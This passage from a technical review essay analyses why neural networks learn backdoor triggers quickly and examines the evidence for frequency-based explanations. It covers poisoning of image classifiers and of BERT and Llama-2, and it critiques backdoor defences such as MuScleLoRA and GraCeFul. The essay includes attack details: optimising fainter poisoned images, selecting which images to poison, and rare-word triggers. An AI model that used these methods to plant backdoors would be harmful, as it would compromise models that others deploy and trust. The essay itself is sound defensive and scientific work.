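$$r(x) = \frac{\eta \cdot x}{\|\eta\|^2}, \qquad r(x+\eta) = r(x) + 1.$$

Adding the trigger raises the score $r(x)$ by exactly 1 for any image. The score's slope is $1/\|\eta\|$, as steep as the argument requires, but its response frequency is very low because it is linear, like the checkerboard score. It is a good detector if $r(x)$ is nearly the same for all clean images, which means that they vary along $\eta$ by much less than $\|\eta\|$. If they vary more, many clean images score as high as triggered ones, and the score alone can't separate the two.

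In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) built an extreme case with three input coordinates. The clean points were $(x, 1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(x, -1, 0)$ with label $-1$, for every whole number $x$ from $-100$ to $100$. The trigger added 1 to the third coordinate. They added one poisoned training point, $(0, -1, z_0)$ with label $+1$, where $z_0$ was one millionth.

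The linear function $f(x,y,z) = y + 2z/z_0$ fits all of this. At the poisoned point it gives $-1 + 2 = 1$, as required. At a test point with the full trigger it gives about two million, so the point is classified as positive. Hayase and Oh used a model based on the NTK rather than a linear model, but it behaved in the same way, and the trigger flipped its prediction for every negative point.

They compared the NTK with the Laplace kernel, under which one training point's influence on another falls off exponentially with distance. Even with the poisoned point in the best position for the Laplace kernel, the trigger flipped only one test point. Under the NTK, influence can grow with distance, so one poisoned example can affect images far away. On CIFAR-10 images of trucks and deer, one poisoned image gave the NTK model a training ASR of 100%, while ten gave the Laplace model only 11%. Both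 models had a clean accuracy of 93%.

This comparison is hard to explain by response frequency alone. The Laplace kernel has the same kind of sharp peak at zero distance as the ReLU kernel on the circle, so as frequency rises, its eigenvalues shrink at the same rate. Two models with a similar bias toward low frequencies can therefore differ greatly in how easily they learn a trigger. The match is only approximate, because the network that Hayase and Oh attacked had smoother units than ReLU. Still, how a model extrapolates seems to matter at least as much as its frequency bias.

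### What one poisoned image does

Hayase and Oh also derived how much a single poisoned image $x_p$ changes the prediction for a triggered test image $x_a$. For a kernel model trained until it fits its data, the change is

$$\frac{\tilde K(x_p, x_a)}{\tilde K(x_p, x_p)}\,\bigl(y_p - f(x_p)\bigr),$$

where $y_p$ is the poisoned label, $f$ is the model trained on clean data alone, and $\tilde K$ is the kernel after subtracting whatever the clean images already determine. With labels of $\pm 1$, the clean model gives about $-1$ where the poisoned label is $+1$, so the factor on the right is about 2. An attack on $x_a$ then succeeds fully when the fraction, call it $A$, reaches 1.

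For small triggers, let $v_p$ and $v_a$ be the changes that the training trigger and the test trigger cause in the model's features, again without the part that clean images determine. Then

$$A = \frac{v_p \cdot v_a}{\|v_p\|^2} = \frac{\|v_a\|}{\|v_p\|}\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two changes. Suppose the training and test triggers are equally strong but $\cos\varphi$ is only 0.5, because the same stripes affect a truck's features differently from another truck's. The prediction moves from $-1$ to 0, which is undecided. If the attacker halves the trigger in the training image but keeps it at full strength in the test image, $A$ doubles to 1 and the prediction reaches $+1$. The weaker training trigger forces a steeper ramp, and the full trigger then travels further up it.

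To test this, Hayase and Oh optimised the poisoned images for a kernel and then trained an ordinary convolutional network on them. The test trigger was the sinusoidal stripe pattern. Ten optimised images gave an ASR of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten randomly chosen images with the usual stripes. Thirty optimised images reached 90.7%, about the same as 300 unoptimised ones. The optimised training triggers looked like fainter versions of the stripes, and became fainter as the number of poisoned images fell.

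The kernel predicted the real network's behavior less accurately when there was very little poison. For a single poisoned image, it predicted an ASR of 85.2%, but the network reached only 11.0%, possibly because the formula describes a model that fits its training data, while a real network may finish training before it has built so steep a ramp. The choice of kernel also made a large difference. The 72.1% came from using the kernel of a network already trained on clean images. Poisoned images designed for the infinite-width kernel, which the eigenvalue formulas for the circle are based on, reached only 23.1%.

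Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, found a similar pattern by selecting images instead of altering the trigger. They used a trained network's features to measure how much a blended trigger changed each CIFAR-10 image, then compared ways of choosing 500 images to poison. The 500 least changed images gave a higher ASR than the 500 most changed, but 500 chosen at random gave a higher ASR than either. Choosing 500 at random from the 5,000 least changed worked best.

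They conclude that the poisoned images should be close to their clean originals and also diverse. Their supporting theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment, because its proof assumes as many poisoned images as clean ones and replaces the NTK with a kernel that decays with distance. But the experiment contradicts the simple steepness argument, which implies that images close to their originals should be the least effective poison.

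### Rotating the images

Nothing so far depends on image frequency. In one kind of network, for a general reason, image frequency can matter only through the clean data.

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, so the layer computes $Wx$ for a weight matrix $W$. If a matrix $U$ rotates every image, the input becomes $Ux$, and the weights $WU^\top$ give the same sums as before, since $WU^\top U x = Wx$. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this to prove that rotating the images does not change the trained network's predictions, apart from differences due to the random starting weights. If those weights are independent Gaussian numbers, $WU^\top$ is as likely a starting point as $W$. Each step of gradient descent rotates the weight update along with the data,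 so a network trained on the rotated images from $WU^\top$ makes the same predictions throughout training as one trained on the original images from $W$. This also holds with momentum and the usual penalty on large weights.

The discrete cosine transform is such a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, which doesn't affect the proof. A fully connected network therefore learns equally well from pixels and from frequency coefficients, and has no built-in way to distinguish a slowly varying wave from a checkerboard.

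Inner products show what remains. Li, Zhang and Arora point out that the predictions of such a network depend on a test image only through its inner products with the training images. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) similarly proves that training depends on the inputs only through their second moments. For two poisoned images,

$$(x_i+\eta)\cdot(x_j+\eta) = x_i\cdot x_j + \eta\cdot x_i + \eta\cdot x_j + \|\eta\|^2.$$

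The trigger $\eta$ affects learnability through its norm and its overlap $\eta \cdot x$ with each image $x$. If the clean images were white noise, with equal variance in every direction, all triggers of the same norm would be equally learnable on average. Applying the principle to triggers in this way is an inference, though it takes few steps.

Convolution breaks the symmetry because it applies the same small filter to each neighbourhood of pixels, and a rotation into frequency coefficients destroys those neighbourhoods. Pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, also breaks it. The effect of convolution can be large. Li, Zhang and Arora constructed a classification task on inputs with $d$ entries for which a fully connected network needs on the order of $d^2$ training examples, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number regardless of $d$. Most backdoor experiments on images use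 convolutional networks, so the architecture could still make image frequency matter in those experiments.

Adam breaks rotational symmetry even in a fully connected network, because it rescales the step for each weight separately. Only reordering the inputs and flipping their signs leave its training unchanged. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the weights.

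Adam could favour triggers that cover the whole image. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) cites a proof that, on data a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent finds the widest margin for a fixed Euclidean length of the weights, while Adam finds the widest margin for a fixed size of the largest weight. With each limit set to 1, a trigger can change the score under gradient descent by at most its Euclidean norm, which is nearly the same for the patch (3) and the whole-image pattern of amplitude 0.1 (3.2). Under Adam, the most it can change the score is the sum of its absolute pixel changes, which is about eleven times larger for the pattern (102.4) than for the patch (9).

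The results of Li, Sun and colleagues give this inference only weak support. On the network VGG16 at a 1% poison rate, switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam raised the blended trigger's ASR from 82.7% to 88.6%, while the patch's ASR rose only from 91.6% to 92.8%. But the patch had less room to improve, and on another network Adam reduced the patch's failure rate by a larger proportion than the blended trigger's.

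### Trigger norm and the spread of clean images

If a trigger's effect depends mainly on its overlap with clean images, its norm should matter only relative to how widely those images spread in the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for the final error of a poisoned model. The extra error in their upper bound depends on how often a clean image differs from its class average, along the trigger's direction, by more than a quarter of the trigger's norm. For a trigger of norm 3.2, that threshold is 0.8. If clean images are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction, practically none exceed it, but with a standard deviation of 2, about 69% do.

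For Gaussian classes, they prove that the best direction for a trigger of fixed norm is the one in which clean images vary least. In that direction, the attack succeeds if the trigger's squared norm exceeds a constant times $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and fails below a smaller constant times $\ln n$. A norm proportional to $\sqrt{\ln n}$ grows by only 13% as $n$ increases from 50,000 to a million. They also show that an arbitrarily faint trigger can work when clean images lie in a flat slice of the input space. This is the limiting case of the ramp, because the trigger points out of the slice, where clean images do not vary at all.

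The proofs assume that clean images become rarer with distance from their class average, and that the loss function is well behaved. They also assume that a model's error on the poisoned dataset shrinks with more data as fast as a clean model's error does. Wang and colleagues defend this last assumption by arguing that the clean and poisoned functions usually belong to the same broad class of smooth functions. But this does not address how long a given network takes to fit the poisoned function, which is the question raised by spectral bias.

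Their experiments only partly support the theorem. In a simulation with two-dimensional Gaussian classes, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class averages, so the simulation can't show which property helped. On CIFAR-10, three triggers more elaborate than a patch changed low-variance directions more than the patch did, relative to the natural spread, but this doesn't show that their ASR depends on those directions. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* reaches the same conclusion about direction for linear classifiers and reports qualitatively similar behaviour in a ResNet-18.

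Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in a dataset and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, note that for images these directions closely resemble Fourier waves, provided that image statistics are roughly the same across the frame. In photographs, the directions of least variance are mostly high frequencies, so under the theorem high-frequency triggers have an advantage over smooth ones.

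The Gaussian case can be worked out exactly. Let $s$ be the trigger norm and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of clean images along the trigger, and suppose that this direction is a principal component that carries no information about the clean classes. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the poisoned distribution chooses the target label where $b(x)$ exceeds one half. Its ASR on images from other classes is then

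$$\Phi\left(\frac{s}{2\sigma} - \frac{\sigma}{s}\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The norm and the spread enter only through their ratio. At a poison rate of 1%, the ASR is about 10% for $s/\sigma = 2$, 80% for 4 and 99% for 6. This formula is a derivation from Wang and colleagues' definitions rather than one of their theorems.

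### How quickly a network learns the trigger

A trigger that works well at the end of training could still be slow to learn, and Hacohen and Weinshall give a reason to expect this. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. In a wide network with $L$ layers, early in training, the weight along principal component $j$ approaches its final value as

$$w_j(k) \approx (1-\mu d_j L)^k\, w_j(0) + \left[1 - (1-\mu d_j L)^k\right] w_j^{\text{opt}},$$

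where $k$ counts training steps, $\mu$ is the step size and $d_j$ is proportional to the data's variance along that component. Directions of high variance converge exponentially faster. They call this principal-component bias. Unlike spectral bias, it ignores the labels altogether.

Taken alone, this would make high-frequency triggers the slowest to learn, because clean photographs vary so little in those directions. But the network trains on the poisoned images too, and they add variance of their own. If a share $\rho$ of the images moves by a distance $s$ along the trigger, the variance in that direction rises from $\sigma^2$ to

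$$\sigma^2 + P, \qquad P = \rho(1-\rho)s^2.$$

With a norm of 3.2, $P$ is about 0.10 at a 1% poison rate and 0.92 at 10%. With a norm of 0.32 and a 1% poison rate, $P$ is about 0.001.

For a linear model with one layer, a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, one can calculate how the trigger's effect on the target score grows. Let $q$ be the share of clean images in the target class, and suppose again that the trigger lies along a principal component unrelated to the clean labels. After $k$ steps, the trigger raises the target score by about

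$$(1-q)\,\frac{P}{\sigma^2+P}\left(1-e^{-\mu(\sigma^2+P)k}\right).$$

The table below applies this to three whole-image triggers, with a poison rate of 1%, ten equally common classes and a step size of 0.01. The clean spreads are made up for illustration. A spread of 3.2 for brightness means average brightness varies across pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column comes from the Gaussian formula above.

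| Trigger | Norm $s$ | Clean spread $\sigma$ | Final rise in score | Steps to 63% of that rise | ASR of the ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening by 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 10 | 0.002% |
| Checkerboard, amplitude 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 898 | almost 100% |
| Checkerboard, amplitude 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 9,080 | 57% |

The network settles on its final weight for the brightening about 90 times sooner than for the stronger checkerboard, as principal-component bias predicts. But that final weight is almost useless to the attacker, because ordinary pictures vary in brightness as much as the trigger changes it. At the start, the exponential term makes the rise approximately $(1-q)P\mu k$, which doesn't contain $\sigma$. So the two triggers of equal norm begin at the same pace, and then the effect of the brightening levels off while that of the checkerboard keeps growing.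 In this model, a high image frequency doesn't slow the initial growth of a trigger's effect, and it makes the final effect much larger.

The early pace of learning depends on the poison rate and the square of the trigger's norm, so a trigger ten times fainter starts a hundred times more slowly. The sine-wave argument gives the same factor. Training time on a circle with non-uniform data has been found to be inversely proportional to the local density of examples. If that also applies here, both accounts give a training time of roughly $1/(\rho s^2)$ when the poison rate is small and there is little clean variance. An experiment that varies only the trigger's strength or the poison rate therefore can't distinguish spectral bias from principal-component bias.

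Some measurements fit this dependence on both quantities. Wu and colleagues counted how often a network "forgot" training examples it had already learned. The network forgot poisoned examples with a blended trigger less often as either the poison rate or the blending weight rose, and when both were large enough, it forgot them less often than clean ones. At a poison rate of 0.1%, individual poisoned examples had large gradients, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

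It is less certain how much of this carries over to non-linear networks. Hacohen and Weinshall relabelled images so that only the first 10, 50 or 500 principal components separated the classes. A convolutional network learned faster when fewer components were enough, with either realistic or shuffled labels. They also trained VGG-19 on whitened CIFAR-10 images, in which every direction has the same variance. Whitening cut the agreement between separate training runs about the order of learning by about half among the images learned earliest, but by much less over the whole dataset. Variance therefore seems to guide early training, when networks usually learn triggers, before other influences take over.

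One of those influences may be spectral bias in the network's own features. Hacohen and Weinshall scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours share its class, since the function must vary quickly around an image surrounded by other classes. On a small set of mammal pictures, the correlation between this score and how early networks learned an image was 0.46 using pixels and 0.85 using features from the network's second-to-last layer. On a larger set drawn from ImageNet, the pixel correlation vanished. This suggests measuring a trigger's norm and the clean spread in feature space once the features have formed, where both may differ from their pixel values.

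A non-linear network can also beat the linear ceiling. For the faintest checkerboard, the linear model's score ends up only 0.083 higher, but an ideal classifier would catch 57% of the triggered images. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single quadratic unit trained on poisoned Gaussian data and shows that it needs a much weaker trigger than a linear model when the poison rate is low. Seddik and Seddik warn that security checks based on linear models can underestimate the danger.

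### Triggers that differ for every input

The ramp works because every triggered image moves in the same direction. If each image had its own random trigger, no single ramp would work for all of them. In a space of 1,024 pixels, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/32$, or 0.03, in size. If the model's features kept those angles, $A$ in Hayase and Oh's formula would also be about 0.03 in size. A poisoned image would then move the prediction for another triggered image from $-1$ to only about $-0.94$, or slightly the wrong way if $A$ were negative.

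Random triggers would also spread the added variance thinly. At a norm of 3.2 and a poison rate of 1%, a constant trigger adds a variance of about 0.1 in one direction, while random triggers add about 0.0001 in each of 1,024 directions. The network could still fit the training set, but only by raising its output near each poisoned image and lowering it again at the clean original. A function with many such bumps has high response frequencies, so spectral bias predicts that the network would learn it slowly. The bumps also would not help the attacker with new images.

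A patch stamped at a random position is a milder case. Patches that do not overlap are orthogonal as vectors, so what a fully connected network learns at one position should transfer little to another. Li, Zhang and Arora give a simple example in which each input has a single non-zero entry and the label is that entry's sign. A network with the rotation symmetry can't generalise from only half as many examples as there are positions. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so a moving patch is still nearly one pattern for it.

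Practical input-specific triggers also share a feature across images. The attack ISSBA uses a trained network to hide the same string of text in every picture as faint noise. The noise differs from picture to picture, but a classifier could learn to detect the hidden string, and the backdoor rule would again be simple in terms of that feature. The frequency principle therefore predicts that ISSBA's triggers should be harder to learn than a fixed trigger of the same norm, but not impossible.

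Li, Sun and colleagues compared ISSBA with two fixed triggers, a patch and a blended trigger, on CIFAR-10. They poisoned a randomly chosen 1% of the images and used six ways of augmenting the data. On a ResNet18, the average attack success rate was 94.3% for the patch, 82.4% for the blended trigger and 74.6% for ISSBA, and the order was the same on two other networks. This agrees with the prediction, but they did not match the triggers' norms, so ISSBA may have come last because its noise is fainter.

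## Is a backdoor in a language model measurably a low-frequency function?

The most direct evidence that backdoors have a low response frequency comes from work on text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the *BackdoorBench* team) argue in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* that language models learn backdoors quickly because the backdoor rule varies more slowly than the rules of the ordinary task. They define frequency as that of the mapping from input to output, so their claim is about spectral bias in the proper sense.

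### The measurement on BERT

SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Its training set has 6,920 sentences, averaging 19 words each. Wu and colleagues poisoned it with two triggers: a set of four rare strings ("cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq") and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". They then trained BERT, a widely used transformer, to classify the reviews.

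BERT converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a whole sentence becomes one long vector. This gives text a notion of distance, which the Gaussian filter from the image experiments needs. Wu and colleagues treated the trained network as two mappings. The clean mapping takes ordinary sentences to their true labels, and the backdoor mapping takes triggered sentences to the target label. They filtered the network's outputs $y$ into a low part and a high part for each mapping, and computed two ratios during training:

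$$\text{LFR} = \frac{\|y^{\text{low}}\|}{\|y\|}, \qquad \text{HFR} = \frac{\|y^{\text{high}}\|}{\|y\|}.$$

The backdoor mapping's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout. The clean mapping's high-frequency ratio rose gradually, while the backdoor mapping's was typically about a hundred times smaller.

They also filtered the correct labels $t$ into low- and high-frequency parts and tracked the relative error of each, as in the image experiments. Low-frequency errors fell faster than high-frequency ones. The low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly for the backdoor, while it declined slowly for the clean mapping. They conclude from this that the backdoor converges faster because it is a lower-frequency function.

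### A constant label has no high-frequency part

The difficulty is that all triggered sentences have the same label. Suppose the filter runs over triggered sentences only. Let $G_{ij}$ be the weight that the filter gives to sentence $j$ when it smooths the label of sentence $i$, and let $C_i = \sum_j G_{ij}$. Then

$$t_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j G_{ij}\,t = t,$$
$$t_i^{\text{high}} = t - t_i^{\text{low}} = 0.$$

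Averaging identical labels gives the same label, whatever the trigger or filter width. Once the network fits the triggered sentences, its outputs on them are also nearly constant, so their high-frequency ratio must be close to zero.

The same would happen with any group of sentences that share a label, such as the clean positive reviews on their own. It would also happen if every poisoned sentence had its own random trigger, although the network would then need a rapidly varying function to fit them. Even a network that output "positive" for every input would get a perfect score on the backdoor mapping.

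The faster fall of the backdoor's low-frequency error is also less informative than it looks. When the label is constant, this error is just the error of the smoothed output. Its fall therefore shows that the network fits triggered sentences early, which is the observation Wu and colleagues set out to explain.

Whether the objection applies depends on which sentences the filter covered, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The main text splits the data into clean and poisoned examples and applies the filter to each mapping, which suggests two separate runs, but the appendix sums over "the entire dataset". With separate runs, calculating the backdoor's relative error at high frequency would require dividing by the size of $t^{\text{high}}$, which is zero. Wu and colleagues do not mention this problem, so they may have filtered all the data together, or rounding may have left a tiny number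 in the denominator.

### What a mixed measurement could show

If the filter covers clean and triggered sentences together, the high-frequency part is no longer zero by construction. A small example shows what it depends on.

Take 20 reviews and simplify their embeddings to points in a plane. Nine clean negative reviews are at one point, and nine clean positive reviews are at another, 4 units away. The last two are negative reviews with a trigger, which moves them a distance $s$ at right angles to the line between the two classes. The correct score is 0 for the clean negative reviews and 1 for all others. With a filter variance of $\delta = 4$, the value that Wu and colleagues chose, two points at distance $r$ have a weight of $e^{-r^2/8}$. For $s = 4$, the low part of the label at a triggered review is

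$$\frac{2 + 9e^{-4}}{2 + 9e^{-4} + 9e^{-2}} \approx \frac{2.16}{3.38} \approx 0.64,$$

and its high part is 0.36. The table gives the size of the high part for three trigger distances:

| Distance $s$ | Triggered reviews | Clean negative reviews | Clean positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If the trigger moves a review only a short distance, the label changes abruptly around triggered reviews, and they have much more high-frequency content than clean ones. If it moves them far enough, they have less than clean ones. Separate filters would give 0 for triggered reviews and about 0.12 for clean ones in every row, so the backdoor would always look smoother.

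The distances in this example are made up, but they show that a fair measurement could come out either way. A fair measurement would also have to scan several filter widths, as in the image experiments, but Wu and colleagues used only one.

The filter's distances are questionable for text because it compares two embedded sentences position by position, and an inserted word shifts every later word by one position. For example, "A dull and lifeless film" and "a cf dull and lifeless film" match only in their first word. The filter may therefore place a triggered sentence about as far from its original as from an unrelated review. This would make the backdoor look smooth for reasons that have little to do with how BERT processes text.

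### Sensitivity to single words

For a rule about words, sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-word changes that would flip the output. This measure avoids the problem of defining a distance between inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness.

Consider a rule that depends only on whether each of the four rare words is present. There are 16 possible inputs, and the average sensitivity over them is easy to count:

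| Rule for giving the target label | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| "cf" is present | 1 |
| All four words are present | 0.5 |
| At least one of the four is present | 0.5 |
| An odd number of "cf", "mn" and "bb" are present | 3 |
| An odd number of all four are present | 4 |

The first rule is a one-word trigger, so adding or removing "cf" always flips its output and changing the other three words never does. The last rule is the parity of four words. The "All four" rule has a sensitivity of 4 when all the words are present, 1 at the four inputs missing exactly one word, and 0 everywhere else, which averages to 0.5.

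For such rules, the link to frequency is exact. If the output is written as $+1$ or $-1$, any rule $f$ is a weighted sum of parities over sets $S$ of words, with weights $\hat f(S)$, and its average sensitivity is

$$\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

The number of words in $S$ corresponds to frequency. A one-word trigger has all its weight at frequency 1, and the parity of four words has all its weight at frequency 4.

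In the word attack, a poisoned sentence contains all four strings and a clean one contains none. The first four rules in the table, including the parity of three words, all fit these data perfectly. The ASR doesn't distinguish them either, because triggered test sentences also contain all four strings. So the training data alone don't make the backdoor a low-sensitivity rule, and if a model learns a simple version of it, the preference for that version comes from the model.

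Transformers seem to be biased toward functions with low sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to its weights raise the error sharply. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that this bias can prevent transformers from learning the true rule when their input features are noisy, because the best predictor from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule.

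But theory can overstate the bias. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, randomly initialised transformers almost never compute a function that is sensitive at every input. One such function is FIRST, which returns the first symbol. The theory predicts that transformers will be practically unable to learn it, but they learned it at practical input lengths. A backdoor that checks for a trigger word in a fixed position follows much the same kind of rule.

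Sensitivity also depends on which changes one counts. If "cf" triggers the backdoor anywhere in a sentence, replacing any word in a 19-word negative review with "cf" flips the output, so the review has a sensitivity of 19. A replacement drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 words is "cf" only about once in 30,000 tries. A backdoor can therefore be very sensitive to an attacker's change even though typical changes rarely trigger it.

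### The defence as a test of the cause

Wu and colleagues based a defence, MuScleLoRA, on their frequency account. If models learn backdoors readily because backdoors are low-frequency, then helping a model learn high frequencies sooner should favour the clean task. The defence is therefore a rough test of the account, although it also changes things other than frequency.

MuScleLoRA has three components:

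- **Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, freezes the model's original weights and trains only small added matrices, which limits how much the model can learn.
- **Radial scaling** multiplies signals inside one of the added modules by several fixed factors. The idea is that $\sin 12x$ becomes $\sin z$ if the network receives $z = 12x$, so a fast wave looks slow to it.
- **Gradient alignment** redirects each training step towards the gradient of a few dozen examples that the defender knows to be clean.

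They trained BERT with different combinations of these components. AG News is a set of news items in four categories. The table gives the ASR, and in the last column the clean accuracy for the word trigger on SST-2:

| Components | SST-2, rare words | SST-2, sentence | AG News, sentence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.63% | 99.89% | 100% | 91.27% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 65.57% | 96.16% | 100% | 89.07% |
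| Low-rank and scaling | 42.76% | 75.22% | 99.94% | 87.64% |
| Low-rank and alignment | 24.89% | 20.06% | 4.07% | 83.20% |
| All three | 12.94% | 18.97% | 3.90% | 86.54% |

Scaling is the only component that is supposed to act on frequency. Adding it to low-rank adaptation lowers the attack success rate (ASR) of the word trigger by almost 23 points on SST-2, but hardly affects the sentence trigger on AG News. Across four larger models and four triggers on SST-2, the same addition lowered the ASR in 12 of 16 cases and raised it in the other four.

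Scaling worked better when combined with alignment, where it lowered the ASR in all 16 cases and also raised clean accuracy. Part of the drop in ASR may come from better accuracy rather than protection against the backdoor. A two-class model with 83.20% clean accuracy misclassifies 16.80% of clean reviews, and some of those mistakes count towards the ASR. With all three components, the ASR for rare words (12.94%) is slightly below the clean error rate (13.46%), so the backdoor may be completely gone.

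Nor does scaling change only frequency. The scaled module computes

$$h = W_0x + R\,(Lx \odot S),$$

where $x$ is its input, $W_0$ the frozen weights, $R$ and $L$ the trainable matrices, and $S$ the list of scaling factors, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. Since the added part is linear, $R$ could absorb the factors, so scaling does not let the module compute anything new. What it changes is the pace of learning. In standard LoRA, $R$ starts at zero. Under plain gradient descent, a factor of 4 makes the gradient of the corresponding column of $R$ four times as large, and then multiplies that column's effect by four again, so the module's output initially changes 16 times as fast.

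The benefit of scaling might therefore come from faster learning in one layer rather than from a change in frequency. Raising the learning rate for the whole method increased the attack success rate, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A better control would raise the learning rate only in the scaled layer.

Alignment has the larger effect, and it needs no frequency account at all. If $g$ is the gradient from a batch of untrusted data and $g_c$ the gradient from trusted data, the aligned gradient is

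$$g_a = \frac{|g \cdot g_c|}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

The vector $g_a$ always points in the direction of $g_c$, and the untrusted data determine only its length. The final update is $(1-\mu)g_a + \mu g$, where $\mu$ rises from 0 to at most 0.1 for BERT and stays at 0 for the larger language models, so poisoned examples never determine the direction of a step in those larger models. Unsurprisingly, this weakens a backdoor whatever its frequency. But alignment without low-rank adaptation did little, with an ASR of 90.13% for rare words on SST-2, so limiting the model's capacity also matters.

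Spectral bias predicts the order in which a model learns things, whereas the ASR after training measures whether it learned them at all. Speeding up the clean task does not remove the backdoor from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that scaling with low-rank adaptation slowed the backdoor early on in Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, but that the model still learned it rapidly later. This fits an effect on learning speed, and it shows why slowing the backdoor may not protect against it.

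A fourth trigger rewrites whole sentences in the style of the Bible. With all three components, it kept an ASR of 33.22% on SST-2, the highest of the four. Wu and colleagues suggest that this backdoor has a higher frequency, so that scaling helps the model learn it too. They did not measure its frequency, and adding scaling lowered the trigger's ASR in all ten of their comparisons, eight on SST-2 and two on AG News. The ASR should have risen if scaling helped the model learn the trigger.

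MuScleLoRA did worse when several of the same researchers tested it on question answering instead of classification. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 to answer questions, with a backdoor that appended a malicious link to the answer. On CoQA, where each question comes with a passage to read, MuScleLoRA left the attack success rate between 72% and 86%. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, it cut the attack success rate to almost zero, but accuracy fell to about 39%. The model had scored 54.80% before any fine-tuning, so the defence had also prevented it from learning the clean task.

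### Frequencies inside a gradient

The same paper introduced another defence, GraCeFul, which looks for poisoned examples before training. For each example, it computes the gradient of the model's output layer, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and one column per hidden feature. It applies a two-dimensional cosine transform to this matrix, keeps the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies, and compresses the result to 32 numbers. It then sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This reduced the ASR to zero in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three attacks on Llama-2.

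The earlier claim about low-frequency backdoors motivated this work, but "frequency" has a third meaning here, which is how fast the entries of a gradient change from one row or column to the next. The rows follow the order of the vocabulary list, so renumbering the vocabulary would change these frequencies completely without changing what the model computes. They therefore don't measure response frequency.

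The cosine transform cannot create the separation between the clusters either, because GraCeFul clusters gradients by angle and the transform is a rotation, which leaves those angles unchanged. Only discarding the high frequencies afterward can affect the clustering. The published ablations vary the layer and the clustering algorithm but never leave out the transform, so they don't show whether it helps.

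A simpler explanation for the clusters is the attacker's text. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, give the output layer's gradient as

$$\sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution over words at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct word, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. Every poisoned answer ends with the same malicious phrase, so poisoned gradients have large entries in the same rows. That alone could make them cluster. It would also explain why GraCeFul failed when it used gradients from the first layer, with an ASR of up to 99%, while the last attention layer worked as well as the output layer. The researchers attribute this to deeper layers amplifying differences in frequency, but deeper layers are also closer to the output text.

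GradSentry drops the cosine transform and still finds the poisoned examples. It takes the 16 largest singular values of each gradient, rescales them to shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, and computes the entropy

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

The entropy is near 0 when one singular value dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are the same. Poisoned examples had higher entropy, and on Llama-2 the method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It was less precise on WebQA, a set of web-search questions, where, judging by the published scores, 42% to 47% of the examples it discarded were clean.

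Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the fact that a poisoned example has to preserve the normal task and also encode the backdoor, which they say spreads its gradient over more directions. Longer answers could have the same effect, because the gradient is a sum with one term per word, and attaching a malicious phrase to a short answer adds many terms. A control with long but harmless answers would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the method measures singular values, so its success is not evidence about response frequency.

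*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the gradient transform to federated training, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. When each of ten organisations ran GraCeFul on its own share of WebQA, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, because the clusters were unreliable with so little data. ProtegoFed, which compares cluster centres across organisations, found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples on four datasets.

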